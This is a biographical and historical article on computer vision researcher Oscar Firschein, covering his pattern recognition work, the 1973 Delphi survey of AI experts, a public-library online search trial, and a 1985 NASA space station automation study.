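# Oscar Firschein: computer vision researcher, DARPA program manager and co-author of a 1973 AI forecast

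## Career and early work on pattern recognition at Lockheed

Oscar Firschein (April 15, 1927 – March 5, 2025) was an American engineer and computer scientist. He worked on pattern recognition, the use of computers to sort inputs such as images or signals into categories, and on computer vision, which aims to make computers extract information about the world from images. He did most of this research in California, first at the aerospace company Lockheed and then at SRI (the Stanford Research Institute, later SRI International). He later managed research at DARPA, the US defense research agency. In 1973 he was the first author of one of the earliest surveys to ask AI researchers when AI products would arrive and whether they would be good for society. ML Anthology's *IJCAI 1973* (1973) lists his co-authors as Martin Fischler, L. Stephen Coles and Jay M. Tenenbaum.

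The Almanac's obituary, *Oscar Firschein*, calls him a pioneer of early AI research who, "along with the founders of AI", influenced satellite image recognition, autonomous land vehicles, remotely piloted aircraft and the automation of NASA's space station. It cites no papers or dates for this influence and doesn't mention the survey. A shorter notice in the Mountain View Voice (2025), published six days after his death, makes much the same claim. It places the pioneering research in Brooklyn, where he grew up, but his published research came decades later, from the other side of the country.

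Firschein was the son of a Brooklyn printer. He earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at the City College of New York and a master's in applied mathematics at the University of Pittsburgh. He worked on construction projects for the Army Corps of Engineers, including a very large dam and a hospital. He also programmed what The Almanac calls "one of the first modern computers" for the aircraft maker Republic Aviation. In the 1960s he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to join the Lockheed Palo Alto Research Laboratory.

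His publications give only rough dates for his later posts. He was at Lockheed by 1963 and into the 1970s, at SRI by the mid-1980s, and at DARPA in the 1990s. At SRI he belonged to the Perception Group of the Artificial Intelligence Center, and at DARPA he ran the program in image understanding, the agency's name for research on software that interprets images. He also taught and consulted at Stanford, Berkeley and San Jose State. After his engineering career, he earned a master's in liberal arts at Stanford in 2000 and edited the degree program's literary magazine, *Tangents*, for almost a decade.

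Firschein wrote two memoirs, finishing the second in the month he died. One of them, *A Serendipic Life*, takes its title from "serendipity" because he thought happy accidents had shaped his life. In *The Exciting Days of Early Radio*, a set of excerpts from that book, he recalls a two-tube radio kit that his mother bought him in Manhattan. He followed the wiring instructions and checked every connection twice, but got no sound. A repairman downstairs wiggled the wires until bits of solder fell off. The wiring was correct, but Firschein had not held the iron in place long enough for the joints to fuse. He soldered them all again, and the tubes lit up.

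At Lockheed, Firschein wrote most of his research papers with Martin Fischler, another electrical engineer from City College. Fischler was five years younger but had been at the company since 1958, and had a doctorate from Stanford. Both later moved to SRI. They published together from 1963 to 1987, when their books on intelligence and computer vision appeared. VisionBib, a computer vision bibliography, lists six of their joint titles, including one on the difficulties of reading industrial X-rays.

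### Several prototypes for one category

The 1963 paper dealt with automatic subclass determination, a problem that arises from the way a simple recognition program stores what it has learned. The program reduces each input to a few measurements, or features. From examples whose categories are known, it computes one typical case, or prototype, for each category, usually by averaging that category's examples. It then assigns each new input to the category with the nearest prototype.

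This works as long as the members of a category have similar features, but often they don't. People write the numeral seven with and without a crossbar, and the same lake can look nearly black in one aerial photograph and white in another, depending on the sun.

Suppose a program has to tell water from forest by brightness alone, on a scale from 0 to 10. In this made-up example, it has four readings for water (1, 2, 9 and 10) and two for forest (5 and 6). Both sets average 5.5, so the two prototypes are the same and the program can only guess, although a person could easily separate the six readings by eye. The water prototype also doesn't match the brightness of any water in the sample.

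If the program splits water into two subclasses, dark and glaring, their prototypes are at 1.5 and 9.5, and the forest prototype stays at 5.5. Readings below 3.5 are nearest to dark water, readings above 7.5 are nearest to glaring water, and readings in between are nearest to forest. The program then classifies all six examples correctly. It uses the subclasses only internally and still reports just "water" or "forest".

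A person could draw that split by hand for one feature and six examples. With dozens of features and hundreds of examples, nobody can see the clumps, which is why an automatic method is useful. One simple procedure goes through a category's examples in turn, starting a group with the first. Each later example joins the nearest group if it lies within a set distance of that group's average, and otherwise starts a new group. With the distance set at 3, the water readings fall into the two groups above. The reading of 1 starts a group, 2 joins it, 9 is too far away and starts another, and 10 joins 9.

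The grouping depends on that distance. At 10, all four readings fall into one group and the original failure returns. If the distance is 0.5, every example becomes its own subclass. The program has then memorized its sample, including any accidental features, and it needs more storage and more comparisons for each new input, which was a real burden on the computers of 1963. A sensible check is to hold back some examples and see which setting classifies them best. Researchers now call this family of methods clustering.

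Dividing classes into subclasses doesn't help if the chosen features can't distinguish them. For example, a classifier using only brightness can't separate glaring water from equally bright fresh snow, however many prototypes it has. Firschein also worked on choosing features, and VisionBib lists a paper he wrote with R. L. Mattson on constructing "feature words" for pattern recognition.

### Describing pictures in words

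A recognition program of this kind returns only a label, however good its features, and a label records little of what a photograph shows. Two pictures labeled "harbor" may have little else in common. By the end of the 1960s Fischler was trying to replace the label with a description. Fischler (1969), in *Machine Perception and Description of Pictorial Data*, presented a computer system that described a limited class of graphical objects in words. It then classified each object by comparing its description with a reference set of descriptions like those people would give. Because the prototypes in such a system are verbal descriptions rather than averaged measurements, a person could in principle teach it a new category by describing one.

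Firschein and Fischler produced two papers in 1971 on how to describe pictures. They presented *A Study in Descriptive Representation of Pictorial Data* at an AI conference in September, and the journal *Pattern Recognition* published a version of it at the end of 1972. *Describing and Abstracting Pictorial Structures* appeared in the same journal in November 1971.

The conference paper begins with the robot projects of the day, whose programs described a scene for immediate use, so that a mechanical arm could stack blocks or a robot could cross a room. The *Proceedings of the Second International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (1971) contain examples of this work, including papers on following edges, extracting line drawings of solid objects, recognizing polyhedra with a range finder, and using a camera and an arm to solve "Instant Insanity", a puzzle with four colored cubes.

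A program's immediate goal determines what belongs in the description. A block-stacking program needs the position, size and orientation of each block. The puzzle program also needs the colors of the faces, because the puzzle depends on them. Both can ignore the wall behind the table. Firschein and Fischler wanted a description in general terms "for an unspecified future use", so they had no immediate goal to determine what to keep.

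They had two applications in mind. An advanced robot might build up an "encyclopedia" of descriptions, as a person does, and draw on it later when needed. A computer might also answer questions about a collection of images by consulting stored descriptions of them. R. K. Summit, who led the development of Dialog, Lockheed's online service for searching bibliographic databases, worked in the same laboratory. Summit's *Lunar/Earth Data Bank Study* (1968) had set out the requirements for a NASA data bank. This related work may have influenced the image paper, though this is a guess.

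Such a description has to record how objects are related as well as which objects are present. For example, one photograph might show a boat beside a pier, and another an empty pier in the foreground with a boat far out at sea. If the stored descriptions only list objects, both are "boat, pier", and a search for boats moored at piers returns both photographs. If they also record relations ("boat beside pier", "boat far from pier"), the program can return the first photograph alone. Properties such as color or size narrow the search in the same way.

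The same scheme lets a program compare two pictures by counting the statements their descriptions share. Here they share two of four different statements, the presence of a boat and of a pier. But the count depends on the wording. If one describer writes "ship at dock", a program that matches words finds nothing in common. And if the describer never mentioned the pier, someone has to look at the picture again to recover that detail.

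To find out what a general description should contain, Firschein and Fischler had human subjects produce descriptions with no particular goal, and studied how people generate such descriptions and what the results are like. This is a reasonable way to set a target for a program, but people leave out whatever they expect any listener to assume. Hardly anyone looking at a harbor would report that the water is below the sky. A computer lacks these assumptions, so an encyclopedia copied from human descriptions would omit the basic facts the program most needed. The experiments also didn't address how a program could recognize what it was supposed to describe, since the human subjects did that part themselves.

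Fischler was working on the seeing from the opposite direction: given a description of an object, find the object in a photograph. His own paper at the 1971 conference introduced the general form of a method that he and a Lockheed colleague then developed into a working program. Firschein was not an author, though he advised on how to organize their account of it. The method treats an object as a set of rigid parts joined by springs. For a face, the parts are the hair, the eyes, the nose, the mouth and the two sides of the head. Each way of laying the parts over the photograph has a cost:

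G = Σ lᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ gᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the position of part i, lᵢ measures how badly that part fits the picture at that position, and gᵢⱼ measures how far the spring between parts i and j has stretched. The program searches for the arrangement with the lowest total. The model uses springs because parts are ambiguous on their own. A detector for human torsos will respond at several places in a picture, and the true torso may be one of the weaker candidates. Only the head, arms and legs around it identify it, and each of those is just as doubtful without the torso.

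The program therefore had to compare whole arrangements of parts, which could take a lot of computing time. Suppose an object has six parts and the picture has 50 by 30 points. If the first part can go at any point and each of the others can occupy ten positions relative to the part before it, there are 1,500 × 10⁵, or 150 million, arrangements. At a thousandth of a second each, a computer would need nearly two days to try them all. Fischler and his colleague placed the parts one after another and used a shortcut related to dynamic programming, a technique that stores the best partial solutions to avoid recomputing them. In each test, a person told the program what to look for. On an IBM 360/40, it took about 48 seconds to process a face picture of 35 by 39 points. It also placed descriptions correctly on terrain images with little noise or distortion, but harder terrain tests were still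 to come in 1973.

At the start of the 1970s, the Lockheed researchers had a program that described a restricted class of drawings in words, a program that found a described object in a small photograph, and a study of how people describe things in general. They had no program that could take an arbitrary photograph and write the description Firschein and Fischler wanted, which took about forty more years to achieve. *Automatic Description Generation from Images* (2016), a survey, reports that a large literature on the task had appeared over the previous five years. It also restates the old difficulty of deciding what to include, saying that a list of everything a detector finds in an image is useless as a description, which should mention "all and only the important things".

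In 2025 and 2026 the usual tool is a single neural network, trained on many images and texts, which takes a picture and a written instruction and composes the description directly. One instruction in *Relational Visual Similarity* (2025) is to write a single caption that states the idea several images share and leaves blanks for what varies, as in "Image of using {Fruit} to create a {Animal}". The instruction supplies a goal, which Firschein and Fischler's subjects did not have, and the network can process the picture again when someone has a new question.

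## The 1973 survey of AI experts

Firschein and Fischler were still publishing their work on picture description when the survey began. In October 1972 SIGART, the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI, announced the project in its newsletter (SIGART 1972). The organizers wanted to estimate how probable particular technical advances were and how each would affect society. Three groups would write the questionnaire together through their chapters in the San Francisco Bay Area: SIGART, the IEEE Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society (an engineers' association), and the World Future Society, whose members are interested in forecasting. Steve Coles, who edited the newsletter and worked at SRI, considered distributing the questionnaire through the newsletter or over the ARPANET, DARPA's early computer network. He asked anyone who wanted to help design it to contact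 him.

The announcement doesn't mention Firschein. Lockheed's laboratory in Palo Alto was close to SRI in Menlo Park, so he may have answered the invitation, or Coles may have asked him. The paper came out ten months later with two authors from Lockheed and two from SRI. Firschein was listed first, though Coles comes first alphabetically. This may be because Firschein did most of the work, but that is also a guess.

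In a 1973 report published by Britain's Science Research Council (SRC), the British mathematician James Lighthill argued that AI had fallen far short of its promises, partly because methods that solved toy problems needed far too much computing on real ones. The British government then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, DARPA's AI funding also fell at about this time, and some histories date the first "AI winter", or slump in the field, to 1973. In August 1973, the month Firschein's paper appeared, SIGART (1973) ran an item headed "SRC threatens British robot research".

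### The Delphi method

The survey was a Delphi study, a way of questioning a group of experts without bringing them together. RAND, a California research organization, developed the method in the late 1940s. Each expert answers a questionnaire anonymously. The organizers then send everyone a summary of the group's answers, and the experts may revise their own answers in another round. Anonymity is meant to keep a famous or forceful member from swaying the others.

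In a made-up example, seven researchers estimate when a robot will first be able to clear a dinner table, and they answer 1976, 1980, 1982, 1985, 1990, 2000 and 2020. The median, or middle answer, is 1985. The quartiles, which mark off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers, are 1980 and 2000. The organizers send these three dates to the panel and ask anyone whose answer is outside the quartiles to explain it. The researcher who answered 2020 points out that the robot would have to see clear glass, and the organizers pass this on. In the second round the answers are 1980, 1982, 1985, 1988, 1990, 1995 and 2015. The median has moved to 1988, and the quartiles to 1982 and 1995.

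Organizers use the median because one extreme answer has little effect on it. The median first-round answer is 1985, while the average is about 1990, mainly because one person said 2020. If that person had said "never", there would be no average, but the median would still be 1985.

The range between the quartiles has also shrunk, from 20 years to 13. We can't tell from the dates alone whether the panel learned something from the point about glass or some members just didn't want to be far from the others.

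### Hypothetical products

In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), Firschein, Fischler and colleagues first defined the areas of AI and devised hypothetical products that might come from progress in the field. They then ran the Delphi study, asking AI experts when each product would first be shown to work (the prototype date) and when it would be on sale (the commercial date). The experts also judged whether the products' applications and social implications were possible, and whether they were desirable.

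Firschein and his co-authors described machines as "still remote" from intelligence comparable in complexity to human thought. But they studied AI's effects on society because computer applications were becoming more sophisticated and so had more influence on people's lives.

The announcement had mentioned probabilities, but the survey asked for dates. A date is easier to give but carries less information. Someone who answers 1985 may be nearly certain of it or may think it only slightly more likely than 1995, and the answer looks the same in the results either way.

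Asking about products avoids one serious problem. Two experts who agree about every technical question may still give different dates for when machines will be intelligent, because they mean different things by "intelligent". A product is more definite, and forecasting one doesn't require a theory of how the whole field will develop.

Chess shows why this is useful. The SIGART newsletter that announced the survey rated the best chess program at about 1500 on the US Chess Federation's scale, against 800 for the average player and 2824 for Bobby Fischer. The same issue reported that the mathematician I. J. Good, an expert chess player, believed an "ultra-intelligent machine", superior to people in every kind of thought, would be at most five years away once a program could beat the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but no ultra-intelligent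 machine had appeared by 2002. A forecaster who predicted only when a program would beat the champion could have been right without also having to predict correctly when an ultra-intelligent machine would appear.

The two dates were also useful because the gap between them can be long. In 1995, Carnegie Mellon researchers crossed the United States in a car that a computer steered for almost the whole trip, but the public could not hail a driverless car until about 2020. The first date depended mostly on research. The second also depended on cost, reliability, and what regulators and passengers would accept, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of most of these.

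AI researchers also have no special knowledge of what is good for society, and their own funding may depend on the answer. Later events can show whether a product arrived by the predicted date, but they can't settle whether its arrival was desirable, because people may disagree about that indefinitely. The answers about desirability are best read as a record of what AI researchers hoped for and worried about.

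### Reception and criticism

Firschein and his co-authors presented the paper at the third International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, held at Stanford from August 20 to 23, 1973. The conference proceedings list it in a session on the applications and implications of AI. It was the only paper in the session about society, as the other four were about chess, computer-aided teaching and two problems in chemistry.

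Rob Kling, who was then studying the political effects of computers at the University of California, Irvine, responded in the SIGART newsletter that October. In *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence*, Kling (1973) called the conference's interest in social questions a "timely burst of attention". Besides the Delphi paper, the conference had included three sessions on AI's funding, applications and impact. Kling's references include his own memo on how urban data systems shift power, and an article on the political economy of health care.

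Questions of power are hard to fit into a Delphi questionnaire. If a city buys a system that combines its police, tax and welfare records, officials might find it very desirable even if the people in the records don't. A panel that rates the system "fairly desirable" has averaged over these groups or, more likely, thought about only one of them. A better questionnaire could include a separate rating for each group, but someone would first have to realize that their interests differ.

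The Delphi method itself also drew criticism. In 1974, RAND published an analysis of its own method in which Harold Sackman recommended that organizations stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had shown it to be scientifically sound. By then, companies, governments and universities had sponsored hundreds of Delphi studies on a vast range of topics.

One objection is that a panel can agree and still be wrong. Feedback tends to bring answers together even if nobody has learned anything, and a reader who sees only the narrow final range may mistake it for precision. Another is that people who agree to answer a survey about the future of AI may be unusually excited or worried about it. This is still a problem. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, used Delphi to choose questions for study. It reports that 15 of the 32 invited experts replied, and describes this rate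 as similar to that of previous studies.

Defenders of Delphi answered that badly run studies were no argument against the method. They could also point to experiments at RAND in which panels answered questions whose true answers the researchers knew. In the first round, the average error was larger when the answers were more spread out, so close agreement was some evidence of accuracy. Between rounds, how much people changed their answers depended on their distance from the true answer as well as from the group's median. If they had only been conforming, the distance from the median alone should have explained the changes.

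This is decent evidence that feedback can do more than produce conformity. It's weaker support for using feedback to forecast AI, because a panel estimating a known quantity has relevant facts to draw on. In 1973 nobody had the corresponding facts about household robots, for example, and all the experts could have made the same mistake, in which case their first answers would have agreed closely but been wrong.

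The best defense of using Delphi in 1973 was probably that there was no good alternative. Donald Michie, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, wrote in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) that an objective basis for predicting AI's development and social impact was "lacking at present", which left only samples of opinion. He had collected such a sample himself.

### Michie's poll

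Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972, all working in AI or close to it. This was an ordinary opinion poll, separate from the Delphi study, but Firschein and his co-authors reprinted some of its results in their paper. The respondents estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with intelligence "at adult human level":

| Time from 1972 | Calendar years | Share of respondents |
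|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | By 1992 | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 1992 to 2022 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | After 2022 | 42% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The median answer falls in the middle group and would be about 42 years, or 2014, if the answers in that group were spread evenly.

Michie also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called it negligible. Most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Respondents could have meant quite different probabilities by these words, so it's hard to compare their answers with those of later surveys. Most respondents also thought that success in AI would enhance human intellectual and cultural life.

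The 27% who expected human-level systems by 1992 were wrong, and the people who expected a long wait did best. The other two groups are harder to score because the poll didn't define "adult human level". The best AI models of late 2026 are better than nearly all adults at mathematics and programming. Someone who counts conversation and written work might date human-level AI to the early 2020s, close to the boundary between the groups. Someone who also requires the physical skills of an ordinary adult could say that it still hasn't happened.

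### The same fields in 2026

Michie also described what AI programs could do in 1973, which gives a starting point for judging how the areas have changed.

Michie called language interpretation "the graveyard of many well-financed projects" for machine translation. To translate a sentence, a program often has to know what a pronoun refers to. He borrowed an example from the AI researcher Terry Winograd, in which city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence". Here "they" means the councilmen, but if the sentence ends "because they advocated revolution", it means the women. Both sentences have the same grammatical structure, so a reader has to know something about councils and demonstrations to tell who "they" are.

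Michie concluded that translation programs would need a great deal of knowledge about the world, and this has held up well. As of 2026, AI models routinely translate between major languages and easily handle sentences like Winograd's. They acquired their knowledge by training on enormous quantities of text, rather than from facts and rules written by people. Michie had described this ability to learn general patterns from examples, or inductive generalization, as the most interesting and least understood part of intelligence.

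In chemistry, a program called DENDRAL already outperformed postdoctoral chemists at identifying certain classes of organic compounds from laboratory measurements. Its success depended on a stored theory of which molecules are stable. For one compound, the chemical formula allowed more than 11 million structures, and the theory and measurements reduced them to 22,366. Data on one type of atom group then left only one. Such programs could be very good within a narrow specialty, but people had to supply the theory for each new specialty. A single AI model can now discuss chemistry, medicine and law, and tutor a student in any of them.

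Robotics has moved more slowly. A robot at Stanford could assemble a water pump from two pieces, a gasket and six screws, working by touch. Michie warned that such tasks look easy only because people have practiced them since childhood. He argued that a trip to the tobacconist was much harder to automate than the Apollo flights to the Moon, because the door might be locked or the stairs blocked, and no programmer could prepare for every case. In 2026 driverless taxis can handle busy streets, but household robots are still far less capable than people at working in an unfamiliar kitchen. A 1973 forecast that ranked products by how hard the work seems to people would have got much of the order wrong.

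Michie had taken part in a June 1972 working party that also considered social effects. Its members worried that city dwellers would come to depend on computer systems that no one could fully understand or control. They suggested procedures for auditing programs, and programs that could explain other programs. They also hoped for computer aids for artists, composers, writers and mathematicians. Such aids now exist. The worry remains, because researchers can't fully explain how large AI models produce their answers, though they use other AI models to help study them.

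### Later use of the paper

The survey did not become a standard reference, and in May 2016 ACM's digital library listed only one citation of it. That September Luke Muehlhauser used the paper in a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization that wanted to know whether AI's history of failed predictions was a reason to distrust new ones. He used it for the results of Michie's poll, which Firschein and his colleagues had presented more readably than Michie had.

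The poll is useful for this purpose because the famous predictions came from a few people. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser found many other errors in the article. Even real quotations can be misleading as a group, because a researcher who expects a breakthrough soon has a reason to announce it, while one who expects nothing for fifty years may never write about the subject. A survey gets answers from both. In Michie's poll, nearly three quarters of respondents thought human-level AI was more than 20 years away.

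Muehlhauser still judged 1956 to 1973 to be the peak of AI hype, and a quarter of a field expecting human-level machines within 20 years shows a lot of optimism. He had little other evidence for the following years. A collection of 65 published forecasts by individuals contained only three from 1971 to 1992, and he knew of no other expert survey on the question until 2005.

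## Studies of library search and space station automation

In 1974, Firschein was still at Lockheed and was studying how people used the company's Dialog search service. That year, four public libraries in the San Francisco Bay Area began offering Dialog searches to their visitors. Firschein ran the experiment, called DIALIB, with Roger Summit, the head of Dialog. The National Science Foundation paid for it.

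Lockheed had been selling Dialog searches only since 1972, at first with four databases, including ERIC, which covers education research. According to a timeline in Information Today, Carlos Cuadra of the System Development Corporation surveyed commercial demand for online services that year and found no market. He launched a rival service anyway in January 1973. Dialog also found customers, and Summit remained its president until 1991. People may misjudge whether they would pay for a service they have never used, which is a good reason to run a trial.

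### How a Dialog search worked

Dialog supplied references to articles and reports, which readers then had to find elsewhere. Summit explained in *DIALOG* why ordinary classification worked badly for technical literature. A strict scheme puts each item in exactly one category, but an article about birds flying into jet engines belongs under both zoology and aviation. Indexing without a hierarchy was also disappointing, partly because English often has several names for the same technical idea.

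Dialog let the searcher combine index terms. Suppose a teacher asks a librarian for research on teaching deaf children to read. The librarian chooses the terms and types them at a terminal connected by telephone to Lockheed's computer. In this made-up example, 700 references have the term "deaf", 500 have "hearing impaired", and 200 have both, so joining the terms with "or" gives 1,000 references. The term "reading instruction" gives 4,000, and joining the two sets with "and" leaves the 60 references that are in both. Adding "elementary education" cuts the list to 15, which is short enough to read.

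If the librarian had forgotten "hearing impaired", the search would have missed every reference indexed only under that term, without the teacher knowing. Firschein had run into the same problem in his work on describing pictures, when two people used different words for the same thing. In library searches, a trained go-between could reduce the problem.

The library paid mainly for connect time, the minutes it spent linked to the computer. At a hypothetical rate of $40 an hour, a 15-minute search costs $10, and pausing for three minutes to think of a better term adds $2. Planning the search on paper first therefore made sense. Summit told Information Today in 2000 that Dialog's contribution was very large databases in a consistent format, with a flexible and precise search language. The consistent format also saved connect time, because a librarian who had learned to search one database could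 search the next in much the same way.

### Free searches and paid searches

Summit (1975) argued for the experiment in *The Public Library as an Information Dissemination Center*. In the mid-1960s only large government organizations could afford online access to big bibliographic databases. Companies and universities had since gained access as computer and communications costs fell, and the general public was the next possible group of users. Summit also thought the public had a claim to the service because its taxes had paid for much of the work on the databases.

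One terminal went to the library in Cupertino in September 1974. Santa Clara County Library District's *1974 Computers at Cupertino* describes it as part of a two-year trial. The references went back only to 1967 and covered a few subjects, but not the arts, literature or history.

At first the libraries offered the searches for free. When they began charging, demand fell from an average of 90 searches a month to 24. It then rose gradually but had not returned to its old level by the project's two-year report in 1976.

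These figures are better evidence of demand than a survey because they record what people did. The reason for the fall is less certain. All four libraries began charging, so none offered free searches for comparison, and some early users may just have been curious. But demand partly recovered, which suggests that the price mattered more, since fading curiosity would probably have kept demand falling.

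The count also can't show which searches disappeared. A student who could easily do without a list of articles and a parent who badly needed one but couldn't afford it would both have stopped asking. After studying the same four libraries, Michael Cooper (1978), an economist of library services, took up this problem in *Charging users for library service*. He treated information as a "merit good", something people should be able to have whether or not they can pay. He concluded that libraries should give certain users a set amount of free online searching and could reasonably charge the others.

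A search cost more than the connect charge because a librarian also had to interview the reader and prepare the search terms. This took time from the librarian's other work, even when the search was free to the reader. In *The Cost of On-Line Bibliographic Searching*, Cooper and DeWath (1975) tracked the time that 35 people in the four libraries spent on 411 requests.

The main users were university students, teachers, technical workers and librarians. Many of them probably had access to another specialized library, so they weren't quite the new public that Summit had in mind. The choice of databases explains at least part of this. The system had no history databases, for example, so people researching Cupertino's history had no reason to ask for a search.

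In Firschein and Summit's project, librarians became faster and more efficient with practice. The head of the reference department also had a large effect on how well the service worked, so a library couldn't expect good results just from installing a terminal. After two years, online searching had done little to change readers' idea of a public library.

Other public libraries were slow to adopt online searching. Chapman and Cohen, in *The Indianapolis Experience*, cite a 1978 survey in which 42 percent of the largest US public libraries offered online services. When the American Library Association surveyed publicly supported libraries known to offer them in 1981, 610 academic libraries responded and only 53 public ones. The web later removed the go-between and the connect charge for many searches, and anyone can now search ERIC for free.

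### A plan for the space station

Firschein's next large assessment concerned automation for a space station that had not yet been built. In July 1984 Congress asked NASA to set up a committee to identify promising automation and robotics for the station, hoping that the technology would also help American industry. In NASA's *Machine Intelligence and Robotics* (1980), a study group under the astronomer Carl Sagan had already criticized the agency for doing too little with AI. Jay Tenenbaum, one of Firschein's co-authors on the 1973 survey, had contributed to the group's workshops.

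To advise the new committee, NASA hired five companies to design automated systems for the station, and SRI to work out what research the designs would need. Firschein was SRI's principal investigator and wrote its report with nine co-authors from SRI's AI, robotics, computer science and telecommunications groups. *NASA Space Station Automation* (Firschein, Georgeff et al., 1985) works backward from the companies' designs, listing the abilities each design assumed, then a series of demonstrations that would prove those abilities existed, and finally the research needed for the demonstrations.

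Like the 1973 survey, the study relied on expert opinion, but it did not poll a panel. It drew on company reports and informal discussions with people at NASA, universities and contractors, including Owen Garriott, who had lived on the Skylab station in 1973. It did not include any equipment tests with a crew.

They picked out four applications. The two most urgent were servicing satellites, which could keep expensive telescopes working for longer, and monitoring the station's own equipment for faults. The others were manufacturing in orbit, such as General Electric's proposed factory for gallium arsenide chips, and assembling large structures. The companies broadly agreed on when they would need the technology:

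| Needed by | Robotics | Expert systems | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1993 | Remote-controlled arms with stereo vision and a sense of force, then many-fingered grippers | Finding faults in selected station functions and suggesting repairs | |
| 1993–1995 | Arms that carry out simple trained procedures | Diagnosing faults that involve several systems | Turning an operator's general instruction into detailed actions |
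| 1995–2000 | | | Planning complex repairs |
| 2000–2005 | Robots that see, plan and move around the station | Controlling and maintaining a factory in space | Planning for robots that work together |

These dates are when the station would need something, not forecasts of when it would arrive. SRI added its own dates to the research plan for laboratory results and for readiness for use. A dexterous gripper, for example, would have laboratory results in 1986 and be ready in 1992, and a helmet display would take until 1994. The 1973 survey had similarly asked for separate prototype and commercial dates.

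### What was ready and what needed research

SRI recommended starting with telepresence, in which a person controls a distant machine with enough visual, touch or sound feedback to feel present at the work site. The computer would then gradually take over. In the full report, Firschein and colleagues applied three levels of automation to one job, moving a satellite's antenna boom into position for servicing. With telepresence, the operator guides the arm throughout. An adaptive robot follows a prewritten program and adjusts its movements to what its sensors detect. An intelligent robot receives only the instruction to park the boom and works out the steps itself.

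Simple versions of several techniques were close to ready. Software for scheduling the crew's activities could be available in time for the station. Machine vision could probably guide an arm to a standard docking probe, because the probe had a target that showed any misalignment. A cluttered construction site was much harder and involved unsolved problems in image understanding.

Expert systems, programs that reason from stored specialist knowledge, were fashionable in 1985, but Firschein and his colleagues were cautious about them. Very few had got beyond experimental testing. Most could not easily be adapted to a second subject, and they represented only simple kinds of knowledge. A program that matches symptoms to a fault might be adequate for a single pump. On a space station, closing a valve to test that pump might also warm a battery and change readings elsewhere, so the program would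 have to reason about the effects of its own actions while other equipment kept running.

Very little research dealt with such changing systems, and the authors thought the technology was unlikely to be ready before the end of the century without NASA's support. DARPA was spending heavily on AI, but it was mainly interested in other problems. Its autonomous vehicle project involved planning routes over fairly fixed terrain, whereas a robot near the station would have to avoid moving objects. DARPA also had no interest in the problems of weightlessness.

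The authors did not estimate the cost of their program. They argued that the station's needs were at least as large as those of DARPA's Strategic Computing Program, which had about $300 million for three years, so $100 million a year from NASA was "certainly not unreasonable". That comparison is a weak basis for a budget. SRI was also paid to do AI research, so it had an interest in the answer, though its frankness about expert systems makes the technical judgments easier to trust.

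### Crew safety and human supervision

The main safety argument was that robots would reduce the number of spacewalks. An astronaut had to breathe oxygen, put on a suit and leave the station, so in a serious emergency even the fastest crew might arrive too late. An automatic system could respond at once. SRI also wanted astronauts to practice repairing the robots by hand.

A fast automatic system can also do damage quickly. SRI's plan called for the first expert system to control a manufacturing process or experiment by 1992. Techniques to guarantee that such a system could not harm the equipment it controlled were to be demonstrated later, between 1993 and 2000. Until then, engineers would have had to check these systems with less complete methods.

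People would remain in charge. Many expert systems could retrace their reasoning, and a user who disagreed with a step could reject the conclusion, though this would help an astronaut only if there was time to read the explanation. SRI also recognized that supervising a reliable machine is difficult. An astronaut might have almost nothing to do for months, then have a few seconds or minutes to absorb a mass of information and make a very costly decision. SRI repeated a 1983 warning from the Committee on Human Factors, an expert group set up partly by the armed forces and NASA, that this neglected problem could become the most vulnerable part of such systems.

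### What NASA built

NASA's committee endorsed extensive automation in *Advancing automation and robotics technology for the Space Station*. The idea was still popular at the agency two years later. Erickson (1987) wrote in *Manned Spacecraft Automation and Robotics* that the station could showcase the technology, and NASA's *Systems Autonomy Technology Executive Summary* (1987) included demonstrations on the station in its program.

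Years of redesign delayed the International Space Station. Its first module reached orbit in 1998, and its first long-term crew arrived in November 2000. Some of the equipment in the 1985 schedule therefore had no station to be installed on, so not every missed date was a technical misjudgment. The order of events is a better test, and SRI did fairly well on it. Remote control came first, as SRI had recommended. The station's large robotic arm arrived in 2001, and Dextre, a two-armed robot that operators on the ground use to replace failed units, followed in 2008.

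The more autonomous machines took longer, and nobody built the gallium arsenide factory. By 2005, no robot was moving around the station and carrying out general repairs on the crew's orders. Robonaut 2, a humanoid robot with dexterous hands, reached the station in 2011, but it mostly did test tasks and was never used regularly for repairs. Astronauts made more than 160 spacewalks to assemble and maintain the station by 2011, and they serviced the Hubble Space Telescope by hand on five missions between 1993 and 2009.

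Planning and diagnosis software got its clearest early test on Deep Space 1, an uncrewed probe. In May 1999, NASA software called Remote Agent took control of the probe, planned its activities and diagnosed simulated faults. The software stopped when two of its parts ended up waiting for each other, and engineers on the ground had to intervene. Firschein and his colleagues had asked for research on both coordinating simultaneous processes and verifying this kind of software.

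## Books on vision and the image understanding program at DARPA

Two years after the space station report, Firschein and Martin Fischler, his co-author since 1963, published two books. *Readings in Computer Vision* was for people working in the field. *Intelligence: The Eye, the Brain, and the Computer* was for general readers and is the fullest statement of Firschein's view of AI.

*Readings in Computer Vision* reprints sixty papers, most of them from 1980 or later. Fischler and Firschein divided the field into seven problems, gave each a chapter, and began each chapter by introducing the main approaches. The problems were recovering a three-dimensional scene from flat images, dividing an image into parts, labeling the objects in it, working out how the objects are related, storing knowledge about the world, matching that knowledge to images, and designing computers that could do all this.

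A program can't easily solve these problems one at a time. Suppose a photograph shows a zebra behind a fence. A program that divides the image by brightness puts each stripe in a separate region, and the fence posts cut the animal into pieces. The program could group the pieces correctly if it had already recognized the zebra, but it needs the groups to recognize it.

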